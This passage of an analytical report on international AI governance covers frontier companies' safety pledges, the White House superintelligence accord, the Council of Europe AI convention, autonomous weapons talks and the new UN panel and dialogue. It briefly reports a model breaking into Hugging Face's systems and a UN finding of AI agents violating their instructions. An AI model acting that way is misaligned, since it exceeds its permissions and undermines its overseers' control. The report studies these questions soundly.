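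The Seoul text asks for far less than a nuclear regulator would, so these percentages do not measure compliance with it. Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their finding about risk thresholds is more relevant to the pledge, because an outsider cannot tell whether a company has broken its promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous unless the threshold is defined. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Most also used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development.

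Some companies have since weakened their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found 2025 revisions that made commitments less specific or less strict without clear justification. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near dangerous thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the institute. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

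Several reviewers were researchers who share the institute's concerns, which is a reason for caution about the grades. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers of open models, whose customers can add their own safeguards. These points cast little doubt on the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing old and new versions of the frameworks. That finding does not prove that the four companies broke the Seoul commitments, which allow changes that a signer explains in public. But a threshold only weakly constrains a company that can rewrite it as its models get close.

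### Reporting under the G7 code

The Group of Seven, a club of large rich democracies, took a different approach to the lack of evidence, based on voluntary public reporting. In 2023 its Hiroshima process produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, with 11 commitments on subjects such as risk management and transparency. Wang and colleagues note that companies did not sign the code as they had some national pledges. Instead, companies can choose to answer a common set of questions about how they apply it, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation with mostly rich members, publishes the answers. The OECD opened this reporting framework in February 2025 and updated it in May 2026.

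Having companies' answers in one place would have made the White House study easier, because it required searching hundreds of documents for evidence. Common questions also make companies easier to compare. But the framework shares the study's main weakness, which is that companies describe their own practices. A company could improve its public record by answering more fully, without changing how it builds or tests a model.

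### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The newest round of pledges is meant to bring in outside checkers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). All six had also made the Seoul commitments, and all but xAI had signed the White House pledges of 2023.

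The accord is one page long and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists its four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, so the accord leaves out both companies, which had joined the two earlier rounds.

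The accord set no dates, but administration officials and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Promise | Date | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Whether the company announces a team, but hardly whether the team has any power |
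| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Whether an auditor exists, if either side discloses it |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | Whether the company has published them, and later whether it kept to the timeline |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | Very little, unless the company publishes the standards |
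| Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Very little, since a company that holds no meeting can say it tried |

Only the roadmap requires a company to publish something. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* attributes the wording of the last promise, that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, to the White House statement. The promise to form a team resembles the White House study's indicator of whether companies gave their trust and safety teams real resources and authority. Only Google and Inflection could show that they had.

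The auditors could matter more, because they would be the first outsiders all six companies had agreed to let judge their safeguards. SaferAI's review suggests this would be a real change for some of them, since seven of the 12 frameworks it graded scored zero even on internal audit. But the companies choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text specifies no common testing method, and Stan adds that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. The passages in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* don't require the findings to be published. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and the public might never learn what the auditor found.

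The companies' promise to ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways has no date attached, but it may be the easiest to test. If a model breaks into another organisation's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face two months before the accord, the victim can report it without the developer's help. Such a report could show that a company had broken its promise, though a lack of reports would not prove that the company had kept it.

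## Binding treaties: the Council of Europe convention and the autonomous weapons talks

Governments have completed one binding treaty specifically about AI. The 46-member Council of Europe adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. Twenty countries and the EU have signed it, but only the EU has ratified it, so the convention does not yet bind anyone. United Nations talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 and have not produced a treaty.

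### A treaty built to attract signatures

The Council of Europe began preparing the convention in 2019. By the end of 2020, one of its committees had recommended a new binding treaty rather than a non-binding text or changes to existing treaties. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) reconstructed the negotiations that followed, using documents and seven interviews, including one with a European Commission official and two with members of the negotiating committee's bureau. The Commission and the United States dominated the talks, although the United States was an observer without a vote. The Commission deliberately slowed the talks while the EU was still working on its AI Act, and they did not begin in earnest until spring 2023.

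Negotiators had to choose between precise, demanding rules and a text that many governments would sign, and most preferred the latter. Germany, France and Spain were among the EU governments that put wide participation first. They gave up little by doing so, because the AI Act would apply in their countries whatever the treaty contained. The United States wanted flexibility because Congress had not settled on an approach to AI, and American officials did not want a treaty to get ahead of domestic policy.

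Campaign groups warned that the treaty would be a declaration of principles with little binding force. Companies seem to have expected the same and been more content with it. Meta, Microsoft and IBM all took part, but Hoxtell found that companies' attendance at the plenary meetings dropped considerably after a consolidated draft came out in July 2023. They had realised early on that the treaty would place no new duties directly on them. Companies usually keep attending if they expect a treaty to cost them money, so the drop suggests that this one demanded little of them, though attendance is only indirect evidence.

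Governments chose to make the treaty a framework convention. According to *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer the Alan Turing Institute published during the preparatory work, a framework convention sets out broad principles, while an ordinary convention regulates a specific matter through concrete rights and obligations. Both have the same legal status, and the parties to a framework convention can add detailed protocols later.

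### What a party would have to do

The Council of Europe (2024) convention, number 225 in the Council's treaty series, places duties on states rather than companies. Under most of these duties, each party "shall adopt or maintain" measures to reach some goal, so a government that considers its existing laws good enough can leave them unchanged.

| Subject | What a party must do | Discretion it keeps |
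|---|---|---|
| Human rights and democracy (Articles 4–5) | Have measures to keep AI consistent with its human rights obligations, and to stop people from using AI to undermine democratic institutions | It chooses the measures, and the human rights obligations already exist |
| Principles (Articles 6–13) | Put into practice principles such as transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability | It does so in a way that suits its own legal system, and acts on reliability only "as appropriate" |
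| Remedies (Article 14) | Give people an effective remedy when AI violates their human rights, including enough information to contest a decision and a way to complain | The general duty applies only as far as its other international obligations already require remedies |
| Notice (Article 15) | Seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine | It decides in which contexts this is appropriate |
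| Risk management (Article 16) | Have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | It requires testing before first use only "where appropriate" |
| Bans (Article 16) | Assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or ban | It can conclude that none do |
| Oversight (Article 26) | Set up or designate an independent body with enough powers and resources to oversee compliance | It can use a body that already exists |

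Suppose a public authority uses an AI system to help decide who gets a disability benefit, and rejects someone's application. If the system could significantly affect human rights, the convention requires the state to ensure that the system and its use are documented. The applicant must be able to get enough information to contest the decision, and to complain to a competent authority. An independent national body must oversee the state's compliance with these duties. But the convention sets up no international body to which the applicant could appeal.

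Hoxtell points out that the convention creates no new rights and applies existing ones to AI. It could still help the applicant by giving a judge a more specific text for deciding what an old right such as privacy means for an automated decision. The European Court of Human Rights might also use the convention to interpret existing human rights law.

The convention is much less relevant to the dangers governments discussed at Bletchley. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left the convention out of its survey because the convention's rules on risk apply to AI systems in general, not to the capabilities of general-purpose models, the broad category that includes frontier models. Eight of the surveyed jurisdictions had negotiated or signed the convention, but none had thereby taken on an obligation aimed at such models. The convention also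 excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A frontier developer's home government could therefore comply fully while changing little about how the company trains a model.

### Private companies

Negotiators argued most about private companies. Under Article 3(1)(a), each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, Article 3(1)(b) requires each party to "address risks and impacts" but lets it choose how. It can apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change the declaration at any time.

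The United States insisted that states should be free to leave companies out of the treaty, because the Biden administration lacked the legal authority to regulate companies' AI in general. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the US position. The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default, with a right for states to exempt themselves. Hoxtell concludes that the American "opt-in" model won, but Javadi's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* describes the same clause as an opt-out.

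The Council of Europe convention requires each party to address the risks from private companies' AI activities and explain how it will do so, but it sets hardly any minimum for the "other appropriate measures" a party may take. These must conform with the convention's purpose and the party's existing human rights obligations, which would probably let a government point to general discrimination or data protection laws it already had.

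Only three signatories have made declarations so far. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies directly, while Ukraine chose other appropriate measures. The EU, the only signatory that has ratified the convention, declared that it would apply the principles and obligations to companies that sell, provide or use AI systems in the EU through its existing AI Act. This is stronger than a promise of unspecified measures because the AI Act is binding, but the convention adds little or nothing to what companies in the EU already have to do. Hoxtell reports that EU officials knew during the negotiations that compliance with the AI Act would satisfy the treaty.

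The other 18 signatories don't have to choose until they ratify. The most important of them is the United States, where most of the leading frontier developers are based.

### National security and defence

A party does not have to apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that these activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the state's democratic institutions. National defence falls outside the convention.

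ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance* (2024) calls the wording on national security "particularly elastic", because governments can describe almost anything as a security interest. Its example is tariffs on imported steel and aluminium. No international court would review such a claim under the convention. A government could exempt a surveillance programme from the convention by calling it a security measure, although the government's other human rights obligations would still apply.

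According to Hoxtell, the United States wanted the convention to cover national security, but the EU did not. American officials thought that states which respect human rights should not make exceptions for security, and that a treaty without an exemption would keep out governments such as China's that would not accept its obligations. The Commission could not agree because EU member states, which had insisted on excluding national security from the AI Act, gave it no mandate to include national security in the treaty. The resulting exemption weakened the treaty, as did the limits that the United States sought on its coverage of companies.

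The convention firmly covers only the civilian use of AI by public authorities. This still matters, since governments use AI to make decisions about benefits, policing and migration. But campaign groups argued that most risks to human rights come from how private companies design and use AI, and a state that joins can leave its law on those companies largely unchanged.

### The Conference of the Parties

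Once the convention is in force, representatives of the parties will meet in a Conference of the Parties, which can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret and apply the convention, consider additions to it, and help settle disputes amicably. The conference cannot fine a party or order it to change its laws. If two parties disagree about what the convention means, they must negotiate or find another peaceful solution.

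Each party must send the conference a report within two years of joining and then periodically. ICT4Peace objects that the convention sets no schedule for meetings and no common template for the reports, so governments may decide what to disclose. The conference could create a template, because the convention lets it determine the reports' format. The conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the convention's entry into force, which gives the first few parties unusual influence over how strict the reporting will be. Hoxtell sees this as a reason for governments to ratify early, but it has not yet persuaded any government outside the EU.

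The convention itself would be hard to strengthen because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. A party can leave much more easily, by writing to the Council of Europe's Secretary General, and its obligations end on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period.

### One ratification out of five

*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, listed 21 signatories and one ratification in late October 2026. Ten of the signatories had signed on the day the convention opened for signature. Albania was the latest to sign, on 15 June 2026, when the Council of Europe (2026) also gave the total as 21.

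| Group | Signatories | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members (15) | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | None |
| Other countries (5) | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | None |
| European Union | Signed on behalf of its 27 member states | 15 May 2026 |

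The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts only towards the five, because the EU is not a member state. Four more signatories must therefore ratify, including at least three from the first row of the table. Norway, Switzerland, Japan and Canada would not be enough, for example, because only Norway and Switzerland are member states.

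After the fifth ratification, the convention enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month waiting period. If all four missing ratifications had arrived between 6 and 31 December 2026, the convention would have bound its five parties from 1 April 2027. A signatory that ratified after the first five would have its own three-month wait.

The United Kingdom, France and Norway have not ratified the convention, and France has not signed it separately from the EU. However, at least one website has reported that the convention would take effect on 1 November 2025 after ratifications by countries including these three, in an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024).

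Ratification is slow partly because of routine procedure and legal work. The Commission proposed ratification to EU governments in June 2025, and the European Parliament then had to consent, which it did by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов'язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. The Council of Europe (2026) recorded the EU's ratification almost a year after the proposal. Smaller states may have more work because they don't have an AI Act to rely on. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its government still had to analyse the convention and align national law with it, as Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција* reported.

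The delay is not unusual for the organisation. Its data protection convention opened for signature in January 1981 and entered into force in 1985, and nine states outside the Council of Europe later joined it. Hoxtell expected the AI convention to get enough ratifications, but thought it highly unlikely that the United States would ratify it under President Trump. He argued that without major countries outside Europe, the convention could become a purely European instrument with little legitimacy elsewhere.

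Only the Council of Europe's members, the EU and the non-member states that helped to draft the convention can sign it now. The Council of Europe lists 11 such non-members, including Australia, Mexico and Argentina, and five of the 11 have signed. Any other country has to wait until the convention is in force and then needs an invitation, which requires the unanimous consent of the parties. China, India and Russia did not take part in the negotiations, so a single party could keep any of them out. Joining is therefore harder than some descriptions suggest, such as that of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, which called the convention open to all countries.

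### "Expressive hard law"

Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, calls the convention "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site. It is hard law in form because it is a treaty rather than a recommendation or code of ethics. But for now it works mainly as a signal, because none of its institutions has started operating. Signing lets governments say they support the world's first binding AI treaty without requiring them to make detailed changes to their laws.

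Portfolio suggests a political reason for the slow ratifications as well as the administrative ones. The Conference of the Parties could over time create shared expectations about how governments should regulate AI, even though it would not be a court. Governments that treat AI as a matter of industrial policy or national security may not want that, especially if their competitors stay out. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, since the register doesn't show whether a government has not ratified because it dislikes the conference or because its parliament is slow.

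Even on Jimoh's reading, signing has some legal effect. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the general agreement on how treaties work, a state that has signed a treaty must not do anything that would defeat its object and purpose, even before ratifying it. The 20 countries that have signed the Council of Europe convention therefore have a slightly stronger obligation than the governments that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The difference is probably small in practice. The Council of Europe convention's purpose is to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it is hard to name an ordinary AI policy that would clearly defeat a purpose that broad. A signatory can also end the duty by making clear that it does not intend to ratify.

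A stronger argument for the convention is that governments can build on it. Its preamble provides for further instruments on specific issues, so the parties could, for example, negotiate a protocol on frontier models without starting from nothing. Supporters point to the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which has become influential well beyond Europe and now has more than 70 parties. That is a useful precedent for geographical reach, but weaker evidence that a broad text will become more demanding. Hoxtell also reports a less encouraging lesson from the cybercrime convention, that a strong regional treaty can lead states that dislike its standards to promote weaker alternatives at the UN.

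The convention has already had some practical effects. The Council of Europe developed a voluntary method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and made it available even to states that have not signed. In June 2025 it trained about 100 people from 30 countries to use the method. These results are modest, and a non-binding recommendation could also have produced them. The binding part of the convention, which sets it apart from the declarations of 2023 and 2024, has so far had no direct legal effect beyond the weak duty on signatories.

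### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Because the convention excludes national defence, governments have had to discuss military AI elsewhere. They discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This older treaty has protocols on especially cruel weapons, such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons, and governments could add one on autonomous weapons.

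In an interview with Mark Leon Goldberg, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation traced the talks to 2013, when Christof Heyns, an independent expert reporting to the UN Human Rights Council, warned that autonomous weapons might attack civilians in violation of the laws of war. Discussions under the weapons convention started in Geneva the following year. Mother Jones reports that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine now use AI to steer themselves over the last 500 metres to their target.

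The weapons convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set a deadline of 2026. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story in the Jamaica Gleaner, describes it both as a deadline for launching negotiations and as a hope for a legally binding deal that year. A week-long conference in Geneva in November was the last good opportunity to meet either goal.

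Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. According to Mother Jones, nearly 100 of the more than 120 countries taking part pushed to adopt binding rules quickly. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted governments to draft them within a year, and to ban the use of autonomous weapons against people. Opponents included the United States, Israel and Russia, which all produce arms. Campaigners blamed Russia most for obstructing the talks.

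On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but it did not commit governments to binding rules. The proposal from the seven countries failed. Over the next two years governments can propose either binding or non-binding rules, so they could fulfil the mandate and still produce another voluntary text. Guterres, who leaves office at the end of 2026, missed his deadline under both descriptions of it.

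Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while accepting that people could view it positively or negatively. She urged governments to start work at once on the strongest possible instrument. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, a group that campaigns for stronger international law, said that governments had put off the problem for two more years. Max Tegmark, an MIT researcher who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that they had again decided that talking was enough.

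The critics have the better case if progress means a legal limit on the weapons. The new mandate sets a date and at least mentions an accord, but it leaves open whether the accord will be binding. The consensus rule also still applies, so the opponents who blocked negotiations in 2026 can block a treaty in 2028, when the weapons will probably be more common and the opponents' armed forces more dependent on them. Supporters of binding rules made up roughly four-fifths of the countries at the conference, so they would probably already have won if the parties could decide by a two-thirds vote.

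They could instead negotiate a treaty outside the weapons convention, without the countries that object. Javadi considered this trade-off between strong terms and wide membership in 2024, when he used the new Council of Europe convention to predict how AI negotiations at the UN might go. He thought the UN might produce an ambitious binding treaty that major powers then refused to join, as nuclear-armed states had refused to join the treaty banning nuclear weapons. He still preferred that to a weak text, because the parties could try to win over other countries later. A treaty of this kind could discourage some states from buying autonomous weapons, but it would not bind Russia or the United States, which are among the leading developers, unless they joined.

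The two negotiations turned out differently partly because the Council of Europe could leave out whatever powerful participants would not accept. It gave the United States the choice it wanted over how to treat companies, gave the EU its exemption for national security, and still produced a treaty about AI. Diplomats in Geneva could not make a similar concession, because a weapons treaty that exempted the military uses its opponents wanted to protect would have nothing left to regulate.

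### Red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025, during the annual gathering of world leaders at the UN, more than 200 prominent people published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They included Nobel laureates and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They asked governments to agree internationally by the end of 2026 on what AI systems should never do and what people should never use them for, with robust enforcement. The organisers left the choice of limits to governments but suggested examples, including bans on lethal autonomous weapons, AI control of nuclear weapons, and systems that copy themselves without human approval.

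By 5 December 2026 governments had not reached such an agreement. The United States and China had agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that was a political understanding between two countries, and it predates the call. On 21 September 2026 over 20 governments, including Germany's and Canada's, issued a declaration supporting compulsory tests and outside reviews for the most capable models. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and France) did not sign, according to *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*, an AFP story in The Standard. Even with their support, the declaration would not have met the request, because it called for checks on models and did not set limits that no developer or government may cross.

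The Council of Europe also uses "red lines" in its summary of the AI convention, to mean the bans and moratoriums that governments can impose on particular uses of AI. Each party decides for itself whether any use needs a ban, so two parties could both comply with the convention and ban entirely different uses. The Geneva mandate gives governments until 2028 for their talks on autonomous weapons, two years after the deadline in the call.

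## New international bodies and what they are allowed to do

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for civilian AI: a scientific panel and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It adopted the founding resolution by consensus after months of negotiations. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, praised the resolution's explicit mandates, dates and outputs, which they contrasted with the vague commitments in many multilateral agreements.

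Governments have authorized the two bodies only to study and discuss AI, so neither can make rules, inspect models or fine anyone. Whether creating them counts as progress depends on what they produce and whether governments later use it to agree on rules.

### The scientific panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 2025) sets out both mandates and limits them to non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended them from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

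The panel's job is to summarise existing research in one report a year, with shorter briefs on particular themes when it sees a need. It can consult outside experts, but the resolution gives it no right to demand information from companies.

The panel's members first met in March 2026 and finished the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) about three months later, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. They write that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, and that there is growing evidence of AI agents violating their instructions. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The members also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they make big decisions but may get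 it too late for the decisions to help.

The report contains no policy recommendations. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs declined to make any because recommendations would politicise the panel's work. They had little choice, because the resolution requires the annual report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel can tell governments that they cannot reliably control AI agents, but it cannot recommend that they ban or license those agents.

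### The Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue brings governments, companies, researchers and civil society together for up to two days a year. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes it as a non-negotiating format in which participants exchange experience and discuss the panel's findings but do not draft binding treaties. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

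Official attendance counts differ widely. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that the co-chairs spoke of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 UN member states took part, but that is probably the number invited. Even the lowest country count is more than three times the 28 that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

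Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This can hardly be literally true, because every UN member has a seat in the General Assembly, which had already passed resolutions on AI. He may have meant discussions outside the UN. Camelli and de Mooij give a similar figure of 118 countries excluded from existing international initiatives on AI governance.

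The governments did not adopt a text. Instead, the resolution has the co-chairs write their own summary, and the abstract in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI could help development and innovation but has wide-ranging implications, so countries need to weigh the risks and build capacity as well as get access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions affect which countries can develop and govern AI, and closing them will take sustained investment.
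- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

A government could accept all four points without changing any law. "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was one of the meeting's four themes, but it is not one of the four areas of convergence. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the meeting, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

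The Dialogue will next meet in New York in May 2027. The resolution provides for annual meetings but specifies a place and occasion only for 2026 and 2027. The General Assembly will decide in a review whether to continue both bodies' terms of reference. Participants in the forum that Tanner and colleagues organised concluded that the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more. Tanner and colleagues also write that the New York session will coincide with the review, but the resolution schedules the review for the Assembly's 82nd session, which doesn't open until September 2027.

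The New York session could be more important than the first because its co-chairs must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, as an input to the review. These consultations are the closest the resolution comes to a negotiation and could prepare for one, but a common understanding about priorities would still fall far short of a rule.

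The AI for Good Global Commission, another body launched in Geneva that month, also cannot make rules. Its mandate is mostly practical and is to expand access to AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, modelled it on an earlier commission on broadband. Its roughly 44 members include presidents, heads of UN agencies and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. The American and Chinese governments are absent, as are academics and civil society groups (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

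### The network of safety institutes

A smaller group of governments cooperates through AI safety institutes, the public bodies that study and test advanced models. Their network grew out of the Bletchley and Seoul summits and first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name leaves out "safety", which the British and American governments had already removed from their own institutes' names.

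The network's most concrete work has been a series of joint tests. In the first, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in test setup could affect the results. Members then tested two models in ten languages and reported in June 2025 that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in languages other than English. In a third exercise in July 2025, they tested AI agents for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information.

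These exercises mainly produced advice about method, such as checking the grades that one AI model gives another and reading the record of what an agent did as well as its final answer. This matters because if two governments test the same model and get different results due to their settings, they cannot apply a shared risk threshold, however carefully they have worded it.

But nobody has to act on the results. The network also has no right to see unreleased models, so each institute depends on the access its government can arrange with companies. The American institute already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues.

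| | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue | Network of institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Summarise research without prescribing policy | Discuss cooperation and share experience | Develop and compare methods for testing AI |
| Members | 40 experts in a personal capacity | Open to all UN members, with companies, researchers and civil society | Ten founding members: nine countries and the EU |
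| Money | Existing UN resources and voluntary gifts | Existing UN resources and voluntary gifts | Members' own budgets |
| Main output by December 2026 | A preliminary report and a brief on testing AI in local languages | A co-chairs' summary | Joint tests and advice on methods |
| Term | Members serve three years; the General Assembly may review the mandate from September 2027 | One more scheduled session, in May 2027; same review | No fixed end |

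### The climate precedent

The best argument for bodies without powers is that they can prepare the way for binding rules. Governments are unlikely to accept burdensome limits on a technology while they disagree about how dangerous it is. A scientific panel can give them a common account of the problem, and regular meetings can help them find where their positions overlap. Negotiators can then turn those points of agreement into law.

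Climate policy followed roughly this sequence. In 1988 two UN agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research and, like the AI panel, does not prescribe policy. It published its first report in 1990. The General Assembly started treaty negotiations that December. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in May 1992, and it entered into force in March 1994.

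The IPCC could not make rules in 1989, but it was the start of a treaty process. Its example also shows that a panel can influence governments even if it is barred from making recommendations. Camelli and de Mooij argue that work on climate, migration and health advanced only once governments had brought scattered initiatives into a single framework. They propose that the first two Dialogues work towards a roadmap with six annexes, including one on evaluating frontier models.

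The comparison with the IPCC has two problems. The IPCC's report mattered partly because the General Assembly opened negotiations within months, and no such negotiations on AI have begun. The climate convention also set no binding limits on countries' emissions. The first binding limits came in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which the United States never ratified. Even if AI governance followed the same path, the result might therefore be a binding treaty that requires little, like the Council of Europe's convention on AI.

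The two panels also give governments different roles. Governments belong to the IPCC and approve the summaries of its reports line by line, which is slow but makes it awkward for them to reject the findings afterwards. The AI panel's members speak only for themselves, and their report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the UN or any government. This protects the members from diplomatic bargaining but also makes them easier for governments to ignore.

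AI capabilities could also change greatly before a treaty is in place. If governments followed the climate timetable, starting from the resolution of August 2025, an AI convention would be adopted in early 2029 and become binding around the end of 2030. The panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI agents can complete has doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would increase 64-fold in the three and a half years before adoption. Governments could move faster than they did on climate, but the panel's evidence dilemma suggests that they may also find it harder to agree on what the science shows.

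### Doubts about independence and substance

The panel can do this preparatory work only if governments trust it. Guterres called it "fully independent" in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). Members must disclose conflicts of interest and have promised not to take instructions from governments or anyone else. But Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press in July 2026 that the preliminary report does not establish the panel's independence.

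The rules leave some room for doubt. They bar UN employees from membership but not employees of AI companies. The panel's secretariat says the panel could not have done its work without contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic funder. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, coordinates the secretariat and also promotes the UN's proposals on AI. The staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content, which should limit Gill's influence.

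None of this shows that a donor, employer or official changed a finding. Dependence on donors may threaten the panel's survival more than its honesty, since the General Assembly gave neither body a new regular budget. Mishra and Manger point out that the UN office supporting both bodies has only a handful of secure posts and relies heavily on voluntary funding, while the UN is cutting staff.

Some participants in the forum described by Tanner and colleagues found the Dialogue's discussion in Geneva "abstract and high-level", much the same phrase Benaich used for the 2023 pledges. Others saw the first real opportunity for poorer countries to shape AI governance. Both can be right, because including many more governments is an achievement but also makes it harder to reach specific conclusions. At its own event in Geneva, the Global Network Initiative, whose members include companies and civil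 society groups, heard the further criticism that these forums do not show how outsiders' contributions affect the outcome.

Chatham House, a London think tank, is more pessimistic. It argues that UN bodies generally cannot override sovereign states, and that the UN's preference for consensus pushes agreements towards the weakest terms that all members will accept. It thinks a durable system may emerge only after a crisis. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, also said in Geneva that binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. His admission is somewhat more credible because he has an interest in the UN's success.

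Others at the ITU see more promise in technical standards. In March 2025 the ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses), and supporters are building a testing system based on it. Such standards are more precise than anything in the co-chairs' summary, but companies can ignore them unless a government or customer requires compliance.

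### The American rejection

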